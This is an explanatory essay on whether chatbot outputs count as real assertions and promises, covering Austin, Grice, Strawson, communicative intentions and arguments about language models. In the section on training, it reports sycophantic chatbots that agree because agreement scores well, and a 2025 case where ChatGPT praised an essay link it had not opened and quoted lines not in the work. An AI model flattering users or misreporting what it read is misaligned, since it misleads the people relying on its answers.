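# Communicative intent and whether language model outputs are genuine speech acts

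## Speech acts, speaker meaning and how a chatbot produces text

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, promising, warning or apologising. Philosophers have studied speech acts since the middle of the twentieth century, and for most of that time they could assume that the words came from a person. They can no longer safely assume this, because chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language, produce sentences that look just like statements and promises. Chatbots run on language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Philosophers of language disagree about whether chatbots' sentences are statements and promises or only resemble them. The answer affects whether anyone should take a chatbot's word for something, and who is responsible when what it says is false.

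In one invented example, a visitor asks a chatbot about opening hours, and it prints "The museum closes at six today". In another, a user mentions a dentist's appointment, and it prints "I will remind you tomorrow". A museum attendant who said the first sentence would be asserting that the museum closes at six, which means presenting it as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a person who asserts something can be challenged with "How do you know?" and has to take the claim back if they have no adequate answer, whereas a person who is only guessing is not open to that challenge. A friend who said the second sentence would normally be promising, and would owe the reminder.

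### Austin's three layers

The philosopher J. L. Austin supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject in *How To Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures published in 1962. He distinguished the locutionary act, which is uttering a meaningful sentence, from the illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does in uttering it, and the perlocutionary act, which is the effect the speaker brings about by uttering it. In one of his examples, a man says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words with their ordinary meaning and with "her" referring to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is urging or ordering the hearer to shoot. If the man persuades the hearer to shoot, that is the perlocutionary act.

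The attendant's remark divides the same way. The attendant utters an English sentence about a museum and a time. In uttering it, the attendant informs the visitor, or perhaps warns them if they are about to buy a ticket at twenty to six. By uttering it, the attendant gets the visitor to hurry. Strictly, "speech act" means the illocutionary act, and the force of an utterance is what makes it one kind of speech act rather than another.

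The words of an utterance do not determine its force on their own. Austin points out that "It is going to charge" can be perfectly clear in meaning without making clear whether the speaker is giving a warning. "I will remind you tomorrow" could be a promise, a forecast or, from a debt collector, a threat.

A speaker can also utter a meaningful sentence without performing the act that usually goes with it. An actor who says "I will remind you tomorrow" on stage has not promised anyone anything. Austin called such an utterance "hollow or void" and set stage speech aside as parasitic on ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sleep-talker who murmurs "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" without promising anything. It also describes someone who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside.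 That person has said something true without asserting it.

Austin divided the locutionary act into smaller steps, which help show where a chatbot might fall short. A monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has made the sound without uttering the word. A person who reads a Latin sentence aloud without understanding it has uttered Latin words but has not used them to refer to anything. A chatbot might fail at either of these steps, or it might get as far as the actor and the sleep-talker do, and its critics disagree about where it fails. The claim that a chatbot's output merely resembles English is much stronger than the claim that the output is English but nobody is asserting anything with it.

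### Speaker meaning and sentence meaning

Sentence meaning is what a sentence means by the conventions of its language, whoever produces it. Speaker meaning is what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion. The two often differ. If an attendant says "The museum closes at six today" to a family arriving at ten to six, the attendant probably means that it is not worth coming in, which is not what the sentence means. The handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* treats it as a truism that people can also say things and mean nothing by them.

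Speaker meaning does not require words. A person who looks at a watch may only want to know the time, but a person who looks at it pointedly in front of a guest may mean that it is time to leave. On the influential account that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1957, the difference is roughly that the second person intends to affect an audience, here the guest, by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

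*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) uses a hospital case to show how far a speaker's meaning can differ from the meaning of the words. A doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six. The doctor looks at a watch, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse that "she" should receive it in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the drug to Jane at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. The words had a public meaning in that setting that differed from what the doctor had in mind. The doctor did still mean something, so the case leaves open what to say about words when nobody means anything by them, which may be the situation with a chatbot.

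### Four questions that often run together

When "The museum closes at six today" appears on a screen, one can ask four things about it:

1. Is the string a sentence with a meaning?
2. Does the model mean anything by it?
3. Does the output count as an assertion (or, for the other example, as a promise)?
4. Does the reader learn something from it?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. The table shows this with cases that do not involve a chatbot. In each row, someone or something produces the words "The museum closes at six today", and the museum does close at six unless the row says otherwise.

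| Source of the words | Meaningful sentence? | Does the source mean it? | Assertion? | Does the audience learn the closing time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant answering a visitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attendant lying, when the museum closes at five | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actor playing an attendant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Technician testing a microphone | Yes | No | No | At best by luck |
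| Ants whose tracks happen to form the letters | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Electronic sign that runs off the museum's timetable | Yes | Not the sign, perhaps the museum | Perhaps the museum's | Yes |

The liar gets a "yes" under meaning because speaker meaning requires only that the speaker wants the hearer to believe what is said, whether or not the speaker believes it. Williams and Bayne (2024) give the ants example in *Chatting with Bots* and deny that the ants are saying anything, since ants have no intention to produce speech. Visitors can learn the closing time from the sign although the sign itself means nothing, just as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer. So a chatbot could be a good source of information without asserting anything, and it could also assert things that nobody ought to believe.

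Stone and Stojnić argue that when the chatbot Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They set aside the separate, harder question of whether Claude means that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

### How a chatbot produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. To write a reply, a program runs the function on the text so far, picks one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

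The program picks the next token partly by chance. Suppose that after "The museum closes at" a model gives "six" a probability of 50%, "five" 30% and "eight" 20%. A setting called temperature, which Barolo (2026) explains for non-specialists in *From Tokens To Agents*, changes these probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which raises "six" to about 66%. At 2 it takes square roots instead, and "six" drops to about 42%. One visitor may therefore read "six" and the next, asking the same question, "five". The chatbot's answer can change because of the draw alone, whereas an attendant who gave both answers within a minute would have changed their mind, or would be careless or lying.

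A base model is a language model with no training beyond this prediction of text. Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that it has no built-in preference for what is true or useful. It might continue the museum sentence as a novel or an old web page would. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, a further round of training on example dialogues, human preferences, written principles or checked answers. Whether post-training gives the outputs a communicative purpose is one of the main points in dispute.

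Users normally reach a language model through an application. Barolo describes ChatGPT as an application built around a model, with extras such as safety filters, memory tools and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. A museum that runs a chatbot on its website could put its opening hours in the system prompt. The application may also give the model tools. Liu describes a loop in which the model outputs a request in a fixed format, such as a search query, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The sentence "The museum closes at six today" can thus come from patterns in old training data, from the museum's own instructions or from a page that the software has just fetched. The sentence looks the same each time, but a reader has much better grounds for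 relying on it in some of these cases than in others.

Memory works in a similar way. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of how to explain language models to non-experts, describes a chatbot's "memory" as a feature of the application, which adds relevant text from past conversations to the current input and leaves the model unchanged. When a chatbot outputs "I will remind you tomorrow", nothing inside the model carries the undertaking over to the next day. A reminder will arrive only if the application has a scheduling tool and the model has called it, and the user may have no way to tell from the text whether that has happened.

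Current systems also do more than chat. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a language model extended with document retrieval, tools and memory. Some agents run commands and edit files on the user's own computer. Others work on one problem for hours or days. Liu reports that Pharos, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked for 20 hours without human help and found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. Agents complicate the question of speech acts in two ways. An agent that can act over long periods can sometimes do what its output said it would do, so its "I will" need not be empty. Also, much of what agents write has no human reader. In Rethlas, another system Liu describes, one agent writes a proof and a second agent, which sees only the proof and its references, sends back a report of the errors.

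Older text-generating software raised fewer puzzles. Engineers designed a weather-report generator, for example, so that each phrase would express a particular piece of input data, and the output got its meaning from that design. Stone and Stojnić point out that no designer decides what a chatbot's sentence should express or how to word it. Designers shape the chatbot's training, and its calculations then produce the wording.

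To show that a token predictor cannot mean or assert anything, one has to show what meaning and asserting require and that a token predictor lacks it. Some people skip this step and argue that a machine that only predicts tokens obviously cannot mean anything, a pattern of argument that Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers that strike strings. Fluent output does not prove that a system means or asserts anything either, since the system could be reproducing stored text.

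### The main positions

Much of the general discussion, according to the survey in *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), argues that language models cannot perform speech acts at all, or that they can manage only some of them, namely assertions. Stone and Stojnić reduce part of the disagreement to three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot text is meaningful; text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions; and chatbots have no such intentions. Other positions start from assertion and not from meaning. In a sentence each, the main ones are these:

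- Emily Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper called language models "stochastic parrots", hold that readers project meaning onto text that has none behind it.
- Intentionalists make speaker meaning and force depend on the speaker's communicative intentions, and many of them conclude that chatbots neither assert nor promise.
- For conventionalists, shared conventions fix meaning or force whatever the producer intends, so a chatbot's sentence can be meaningful even if the chatbot has no mind.
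- Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them makes good enough sense of its behaviour, which could let a chatbot mean what it prints.
- Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that existing theories of assertion lean too heavily on the human case, and want a more abstract notion that machines could satisfy.
- Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that only something open to sanction can assert, and that current chatbots are not, because a loss of credibility is not bad for them.
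- On the proxy view a person or company makes the assertion through the chatbot, much as a father can make a request through the young daughter he sends to buy flour.
- The quasi-assertion view treats the output as something designed to resemble an assertion, which people hold to similar standards of truth although no one has asserted it.
- Fictionalists such as Fintan Mallory say that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks.
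- Williams and Bayne class chatbots as proto-asserters, which have some of the features of assertion, or have them only in part, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day.

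## What a communicative intention is

The standard account of what it takes to mean something comes from Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which begins by distinguishing two senses of the verb "mean". In "Those spots mean measles", the word has its natural sense. If the spots really meant measles, the patient had measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. In "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", the word has its non-natural sense. The conductor meant something by the rings, and they can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it has empty seats. Similarly, an attendant who says "The museum closes at six today" means something non-naturally, and may be wrong.

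Speaker meaning is a kind of non-natural meaning, and it requires more than a learned link between a sign and a belief. People often put on a tail coat before going to a dance, so onlookers who see a man put one on may conclude that he is going to a dance, but he has not thereby told them so. Grice looked for the further requirement in what the person intends.

### Grice's three clauses

On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends:

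1. to produce a response in an audience, such as a belief;
2. the audience to recognise that intention;
3. the audience's recognition of it to be at least part of its reason for the response.

"Utterance" here covers gestures, drawings and bell rings as well as words.

The first clause is not enough on its own, because it also covers planted evidence. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to believe that the man is guilty, but has not told the detective so. The trick works only if the detective does not realise the handkerchief was planted. Requiring the speaker to want the intention recognised rules this case out.

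But people can also be open about their intentions without telling anyone anything. In one of Grice's examples, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. Herod wants Salome to believe that John is dead, and wants her to see that he wants this, but she does not have to take his word for it. In another, a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. Grice called this "deliberately and openly letting someone know" and distinguished it from telling.

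Grice illustrated the difference with a photograph and a drawing. Suppose he shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would suspect his wife just as much if he had found the photograph by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises what Grice intends. If Grice instead draws the scene and shows Mr X the drawing, that recognition is essential, because Mr X will learn nothing from the drawing if he thinks Grice was doodling. The Open University's course material adds that a drawing of matchstick figures could be a warning or a strange fantasy, and only the artist's intention settles which. Grice concluded that he means something by the drawing and nothing by the photograph. Not everyone shares his judgement about the photograph, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* notes, and some later versions of the analysis drop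 the third clause.

The same contrast applies when the speaker wants an action rather than a belief. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at the driver, but only the wave works by getting the driver to recognise what the policeman wants. This recognition must also give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that the grunter wants him to blush. Grice thought the grunt would not mean anything, because the person cannot choose whether to blush.

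### The museum sentence, clause by clause

Suppose a visitor asks when the museum closes, and the attendant answers, "The museum closes at six today." The attendant wants the visitor to believe that it closes at six. The attendant also wants the visitor to recognize this intention, and expects the visitor to believe the answer partly because someone who works at the museum is trying to tell them the closing time. If the visitor found out that the attendant had only been rehearsing an announcement, the visitor would lose that reason to believe it.

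The attendant could also give the visitor the same belief without meeting the conditions of the analysis. A visitor in the next room might overhear the attendant rehearsing in an empty gallery, though the attendant did not intend to affect anyone's beliefs. An attendant who wants to get rid of a visitor might leave a staff rota showing the closing time on the counter and hope the visitor thinks it is there by accident, as in the handkerchief example. Or the attendant might openly step aside at six so that the visitor can see a guard locking the front door, as in the photograph example. In all three cases the visitor learns the closing time without being told it, unlike when the attendant answers the visitor's question.

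An attendant may have further hopes that are not part of what the attendant means. For example, the attendant might mention the closing time so that the visitor will skip the café. If the attendant is relying only on the visitor's belief about the time to produce that result, then on Grice's view the remark does not mean that the visitor should skip the café.

### Hidden intentions and the regress

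A person can satisfy all three clauses, which were meant to make communication open, and still hide something. *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (Strawson, 1964) describes a man who arranges fake evidence for a claim, knowing that someone is watching. The watcher does not realise that the man knows he is there. He sees that the evidence is fake, and reasons that the man wants him to believe the claim and would not want this unless it were true. The man planned for him to reason this way. So the man intends to produce a belief, intends the watcher to recognise that intention, and intends the recognition to be the watcher's reason for the belief. Yet he has not told the watcher anything, because he is pretending not to know that anyone is there.

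In a more everyday example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dennis Stampe and C. A. J. Coady, an employee plays bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. When he gets a good hand, he gives a smile that looks almost spontaneous. He wants the boss to notice that the smile is fake and work out that the employee has a good hand and wants him to know it. He also wants the boss to think the smile was meant to pass as real, because the boss would disapprove of an open signal.

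Strawson added a fourth clause, which says that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the second intention, that the first one be recognised. He admitted that this might not be enough. Stephen Schiffer, who developed the objection in a 1972 book, argued that the analysis would need at least five clauses, and that someone could always construct a further case with a deception one level higher. The analysis might then require an endless list of intentions, which no speaker could have.

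Philosophers have tried to stop the regress in several ways:

- **A limit on complexity.** Grice suggested that beyond some point the intentions would be too complicated for anyone to have. But he and Schiffer both saw that this does not say where the limit is. It also makes the nature of communication depend on how clever people happen to be.
- **A ban on hidden intentions.** Grice preferred simply to require that the speaker has no intention to deceive the audience about the other intentions. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish asked why an analysis should forbid this sort of deception when it allows ordinary lying.
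- **Mutual knowledge.** Two people who sit at a table with a candle on it both know that the candle is there, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on. Schiffer required the speaker to aim at mutual knowledge of the speaker's intention. He thought that the endless series was harmless, since people who know that Berlin is in Germany perhaps also know that they know it, and so on without limit.
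- **A reflexive intention.** Bach and Harnish proposed in 1979 that the speaker has one intention that refers to itself. In the version that Schiller (2025), in *Directing Thought*, sets out, a person who asserts something intends the hearer to take it in partly because the hearer recognises this very intention, and partly because something in the context gives the hearer a reason, such as the speaker's being well informed. Someone who wants the hearer to recognise the whole intention cannot consistently want to conceal part of it.

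*The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy* (Bennett, 1973) instead adapts a condition on the audience from Grice. The audience must not think that the speaker is relying on one thing while expecting them to think he is relying on another. Conditions that only forbid something are much easier for simple speakers to meet. A toddler may be unable to form Strawson's fourth intention, which is about the toddler's own intention to be recognised, but satisfies a ban on devious intentions without having to think about it.

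### Speakers with no audience, or no hope of being believed

Other objections suggest that people can mean something without trying to make anyone believe anything. A diarist may have no reader in mind. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815 knows that the examiner already believes it. An employee announcing train departures may not care whether the passengers believe the announcements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the examples of people talking to babies and to malfunctioning photocopiers. It also describes a mathematics teacher who proves a theorem and wants the class to believe it because of the proof, which is a problem for Grice's third clause in particular.

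Grice dealt with the student by changing the intended effect, so that the student wants the examiner to believe that the student believes the answer. For the diarist, he and Schiffer appealed to possible future readers. Schiffer also suggested that some of the awkward cases involve meaning only in an extended sense, which depends on the normal one. William Alston reviewed these defences in 2000 and was not convinced. The announcer seems to mean that the train leaves at four as plainly as anyone does. Strawson had already noticed speakers whose job is to offer information in a "take it or leave it" spirit, and suggested that some may be only mouthpieces for another body that has the relevant intentions.

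Another repair weakens what the speaker wants from the audience. Schiller, drawing on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, suggests that the speaker wants the hearer to accept something for the purposes of their conversation, whether or not the hearer believes it. Mitchell Green removes the audience's response from the analysis. On his view, to mean something is to make one's own commitment or state of mind openly visible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who has been arguing about the weather stares at the opponent, puts on a coat with a flourish and storms out. This person plausibly means that it is raining, even without hoping to persuade anyone.

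Speakers may also think that nobody will believe them. A defendant can tell a jury "I am innocent" when the jury has obviously made up its mind, and it would be odd to say that the defendant means nothing by it. This is a problem for Grice's assumption that a speaker sees at least some chance that the audience will respond as intended. David Armstrong proposed in 1971 that the analysis should use objectives instead of intentions. Green and Michel (2022) explain in *What Might Machines Mean?* that a person can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it. The defendant can therefore have the objective of convincing the jury without much hope of doing so.

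Green and Michel also prefer objectives because they do not seem to require consciousness. Some intentions do seem to involve it, especially those that a person has formed but not yet acted on, which may consist partly of mental images and inner speech. Still, having an objective requires more than a robot vacuum cleaner does when it adjusts its movements until the floor is clean. To have the objective of putting a marble in a bowl, a system must represent the marble as something that should go in the bowl, and treat this as a change to make and not as a description of how things are. It must also be able to tell marbles from dice and to infer, for example, that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup.

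Armstrong's change makes the speaker's attitude easier to have but keeps Grice's layered structure, because the speaker still needs an objective about the audience's recognition of another objective.

### Ordinary talk and young children

Even the original three clauses can seem too complicated for everyday conversation. Someone who calls out "Coffee's ready" does not seem to be thinking about whether anyone will recognize their intentions, and the people in the next room simply come and get their coffee. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (2021), Ruth Millikan rejects Grice's whole theory of communication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that hearers normally just believe what they are told, and that they reason about the speaker's intentions only when something interrupts or exploits this automatic process.

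Grice denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". People rarely put their intentions into words beforehand, he said, and others work them out from normal usage and from the situation. When a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, others can tell from the situation that he does not want a bicycle pump. The Open University suggests a comparison with typing, which takes deliberate effort at first and later becomes fluent and unconscious. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez defend Grice by distinguishing what a system does from how it does it. For example, a machine can work out two times two by multiplying or by adding two and two. On their view, Grice described what speakers and hearers accomplish, and left it to psychologists to find out how.

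These replies help with the coffee example, but they also make it harder to use Grice's analysis to argue that something is not a speaker. If the analysis does not describe the processes in people's heads, then showing that a system works differently inside does not show that it lacks communicative intentions. The analysis also takes the ideas of belief, intention and recognition for granted, and Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, finds it unclear how these ideas apply to language models, as discussed in the next section.

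Bennett tried to show how behaviour alone could justify ascribing such intentions. He imagined a tribe that has no language as far as its observers know. One member acts out being hit on the head, and a second member, watching, steps out from under a palm tree just before a coconut falls. The watcher can see that the performance will not light a fire or catch a fish, so its purpose must be to affect him. The performance resembles a blow to the head, and the only useful belief about such a blow at that moment is that he is in danger of one. If the observers know enough about what the tribe's members want and notice, they may find that Grice's account explains the behaviour best, because the watcher saw what the performer wanted him to believe and believed it because he trusted the performer.

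Bennett did not think the watcher goes through these steps one by one. He also insisted that observers should choose the simplest explanation that fits. For example, whether an animal wants to frighten someone or only to make them run away depends on what it would do if they obviously could not run.

Young children pose a harder problem for Grice's account. They communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but the usual tests suggest that they do not understand that other people can have false beliefs until they are between three and a half and four. Deaf children who have hearing parents and learn words for mental states late also pass these tests late, and they improve once they have the words. This suggests that language helps children to think about other minds, whereas Grice's account seems to require that ability first. However, other experiments, which the Internet Encyclopedia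 of Philosophy also cites, appear to show that infants are sensitive to others' beliefs before they can talk, and psychologists still disagree about how to interpret them. Some philosophers have responded by simplifying the intentions that communication requires, often with apes and infants in mind.

### From speaker meaning to speech acts

Strawson connected Grice's analysis of meaning to speech acts. Austin had held that an utterance gets its force by convention, but Strawson thought this was often false. Someone who says "The ice over there is very thin" to a skater can be giving a warning, even though the only conventions involved are those that give the words their meaning. "Don't go" can be an entreaty even if the speaker does not kneel or say "I entreat you". Whether it is one depends on the speaker's situation, attitude, manner and intention.

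Austin had also said that a speaker performs an illocutionary act only by securing uptake, which means getting the audience to understand the meaning and force of the words. Drawing on Grice, Strawson explained that the audience understands an utterance by recognising the speaker's communicative intention. So in the standard case, to speak with a certain force is to have a certain communicative intention, and different speech acts involve different intentions. An attendant who informs a visitor that the museum closes at six wants the visitor to believe it. An attendant who says it as a warning also wants the visitor to be on guard against wasting money on a ticket, and to recognise this intention too.

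The proposal explains some things that Austin had only observed, such as why a speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you" but cannot show off by saying "I hereby show off". A warning works through the hearer's recognising the speaker's intention, so the speaker has every reason to make it plain. People who show off, however, usually do worse if the audience notices what they are trying to do. Insinuation is not a speech act of this kind either, because the speaker wants the audience to suspect the intention without being sure of it.

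An intention is not enough for a speech act if the speaker never expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dying uncle who is trying to leave someone his fortune. Everyone in the room may know his intention, but if he dies before saying so, he has not bequeathed anything.

Strawson did not extend the account to every speech act. An umpire who gives a batsman out, or a priest who marries a couple, relies on the rules of an institution and need not be trying to produce a particular response in anyone. But Strawson thought that in the standard case of these acts, as with warnings and entreaties, the speaker openly intends the audience to understand the force of the words.

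Many philosophers now classify speech acts by the speaker's intentions. Schiller argues that a speech act keeps its communicative significance as long as the speaker's intention stays the same, even if everything else about the context changes. Stone and Stojnić's hospital case makes this less obvious, because when the patients swap rooms, the nurse can reasonably understand the instruction differently even though the doctor's intention hasn't changed. Schiller's other reasons are that communication seems to succeed when the hearer grasps what the speaker intended, and that people are responsible for what they do intentionally, which would help explain why they have to answer for their assertions.

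### What each version requires of a speaker

The table runs from the most demanding version to the least, though the order cannot be exact because the versions relax different parts of the analysis. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in the fifth row, founded Relevance Theory. They replace mutual knowledge with what people can perceive or infer, and treat showing and telling as two ends of a scale. Even Green's version requires a speaker with a commitment or state of mind to make visible.

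| Version | What the speaker must be able to do | Speakers it makes room for |
|---|---|---|
| Schiffer | Aim at mutual knowledge, with no limit on its levels, that the speaker is trying to affect the audience through its recognition of this | People who communicate with complete openness |
| Strawson | Have Grice's three intentions, and also intend the audience to recognise the second | People who cannot aim at endless levels of knowledge |
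| Grice; Bach and Harnish | Intend a response that comes about partly because the audience recognises that very intention | People who give no thought to any further levels |
| Armstrong | Have objectives with the same structure, perhaps with little confidence of success | The defendant facing a hostile jury |
| Sperber and Wilson | Make it evident to both sides that the speaker is trying to make something evident | The teacher with a proof; the man with the photograph |
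| Bennett (enough for meaning, but not required) | Intend to produce a belief, and rely on the audience to recognise this and trust the speaker | The performer in the coconut case |
| Green | Openly show a commitment or state of mind, whatever the audience does | The announcer who does not care whether anyone listens |

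## Whether language models have communicative intentions

Critics who say that language models cannot have communicative intentions disagree about why. Some think the models have no goals at all. Others allow that they may have goals, but deny that those goals could be about what an audience believes. Proof that a model plans ahead would count against the first view but not the second.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses "inflationism" for any attribution of mental states to language models and "deflationism" for the opposite tendency, and notes that people on both sides usually argue about one mental capacity at a time. The capacity at issue here is narrow, because a system could have beliefs or pursue goals without ever intending anyone to recognise its intentions.

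### The octopus argument

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known negative argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They treat meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions people use them to convey, which are usually about things outside language. They argue that a system that learns only from the form of language never encounters these intentions and so cannot learn how expressions relate to them.

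In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how one person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and cannot give useful advice.

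The argument is mainly about understanding, and its implications for intentions are less clear. The octopus has at least one intention, since it wants the islander to think that the other islander is still replying. It is more like the man who plants the handkerchief than like a watch or a thermometer. But if Bender and Koller are right, it cannot intend the islander to believe anything about bears.

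The argument also applies best to base models. A museum's chatbot that has just fetched the day's timetable is connected to the museum's opening hours in a way the octopus never was to the islands. Bender and Koller also expected fluency to fail when a request was new and practical, but current models often handle such requests. Their argument therefore has to rest mainly on the principle that form alone cannot teach meaning, since the octopus's failure in the story now lends it little support.

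Stone and Stojnić name the philosopher Gary Ostertag among those who have developed a related sceptical argument in detail. On this view, chatbots have no communicative intentions, so their text only seems meaningful. The claim that they lack such intentions needs separate support.

### Artefacts and goals

Kant's contrast between mechanisms and organisms suggests one way to argue that language models do not speak. A mechanism such as a watch has the purpose its maker gave it, while even a simple organism works to keep itself going. Someone who accepts this contrast can argue that speaking is a kind of action, that an action requires an intention, and that an intention requires a goal of the agent's own. On this argument, language models do not act, and therefore do not speak, because they are artefacts whose goals come from people.

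Defenders of this argument propose testing whether it makes sense to ask if the source of an error was mistaken or lying. It makes sense to ask this about an attendant who gives the wrong closing time, but not about a watch that shows the wrong time, because the watch has malfunctioned. The defenders think a chatbot's errors are like the watch's.

But people also get many goals from elsewhere. The attendant is paid to tell visitors the closing time, and still asserts it. A Kantian can reply that the attendant adopted the goal and could give it up. But Grice's clauses specify only what a speaker must intend, not where the intention came from, so the argument needs a theory of action that goes beyond them. Piwek finds it "somewhat too convenient" to dismiss language models on the grounds that they lack intentions or goals. Post-training arguably gives them implicit goals, such as following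 instructions and avoiding inappropriate replies, and a system prompt or a user's request may add others. The proposed test also favours the sceptic less than it did, since people do ask whether the model in AISI's 2026 incident, described below, was trying to deceive.

### What training rewards

Stone and Stojnić argue from how developers train chatbots rather than from what artefacts are in general. An attendant who tells a visitor the closing time aims to convey a particular proposition. A reward model scores a particular text at a particular point in a conversation. It need not consistently score texts that express one proposition above texts that express another, and it may simply give higher scores to certain words. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that it is probably P. A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its users, might print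 "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It would print "yes" because agreement scores well, even when the rest of the sentence disagrees with the user.

This shows that a system can earn a high reward without having the objective of expressing anything, but not that the trained model lacks that objective. Developers normally use the reward model during training, and afterwards the program draws its tokens from the language model itself. If the best way to score well on questions about opening hours is to track the hours and put them into words, training could produce a system that does this, even though the reward model scored only texts.

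Stone and Stojnić also find it unclear whether a model trained by reinforcement learning, the method behind much post-training, commits itself to any outcome. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, a person who forms an intention settles a question and then considers only options that fit with it, perhaps missing a better one. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model towards whatever choices score best. This difference is a reason for doubt but does not prove that models lack commitment, because a system trained to make good choices may do better by settling on a plan and sticking to it, as people do.

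They also point out that reward models track the combined preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the current user. The user may not understand or believe a reply that raters like. The writer Amanda Guinzburg encountered this effect in 2025 when she asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It responded "it's a stunning piece" to a link it had not opened, and later quoted lines that were not in her work. Grice's analysis also requires that the effect on the user come about through the user's recognition of the intention. Stone and Stojnić ask what that requirement would even mean for a model that scores texts.

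The point about raters is a strong objection to inferring communicative intentions from the training objective. But a model may come to represent things that its training objective does not specify, and researchers can look inside it to investigate whether it keeps track of its present user. Stone and Stojnić think that newer systems, which write out reasoning before they reply or work as agents, only make communicative intentions harder to attribute, because how these systems make choices is less transparent. This lack of transparency does not make such intentions less likely.

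### The causal argument

Tiehen (2026) argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot have intentions about mental states, the kind that Grice's analysis requires. He takes no position on whether they have other intentions.

He starts from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes knowing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might cause rain, but more plausibly, droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The correlation is the same either way, so a learner with only correlations and no causal assumptions cannot tell which explanation is true. Pearl thinks that standard deep learning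 systems, including language models, are learners of this kind.

Tiehen then adds two premises. The first is that people understand each other through a causal theory, which psychologists call a theory of mind. It holds, for example, that beliefs and desires together cause actions. A system that does not understand causes could not understand this theory, and so would have no concept of belief. The second premise is that speech acts require intentions about mental states, as they do on Strawson's account of assertion.

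Tiehen grants that a language model can utter a sentence that conventionally means that it is raining. He would accept objectives in place of intentions, as Green and Michel propose, and could also accept an account on which the speaker aims to give the addressee a reason for a belief instead of causing the belief. But he argues that a system with no concept of belief cannot aim to produce a belief, let alone aim for someone to recognize that aim. If a church in Murcia used a chatbot to answer prayer requests, the chatbot might print "Please God, make it rain" at the right moments, but on his view it would not be praying, because it would have no awareness of anyone who might understand and respond.

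Several premises are open to challenge, and Tiehen acknowledges this for most of them. Some psychologists think that people understand others by simulating them rather than by applying a theory. Some philosophers think that an assertion expresses a belief but need not aim to produce one, and a speaker might be able to express a belief without having the concept of belief. Pearl's premise is also weaker for current systems than for a learner that only observes. Their training text is full of reports of experiments and causal explanations, written by people who understand causes. Agents also intervene when they change a line of code and run the program to see what happens, and some post-training rewards them for getting this right.

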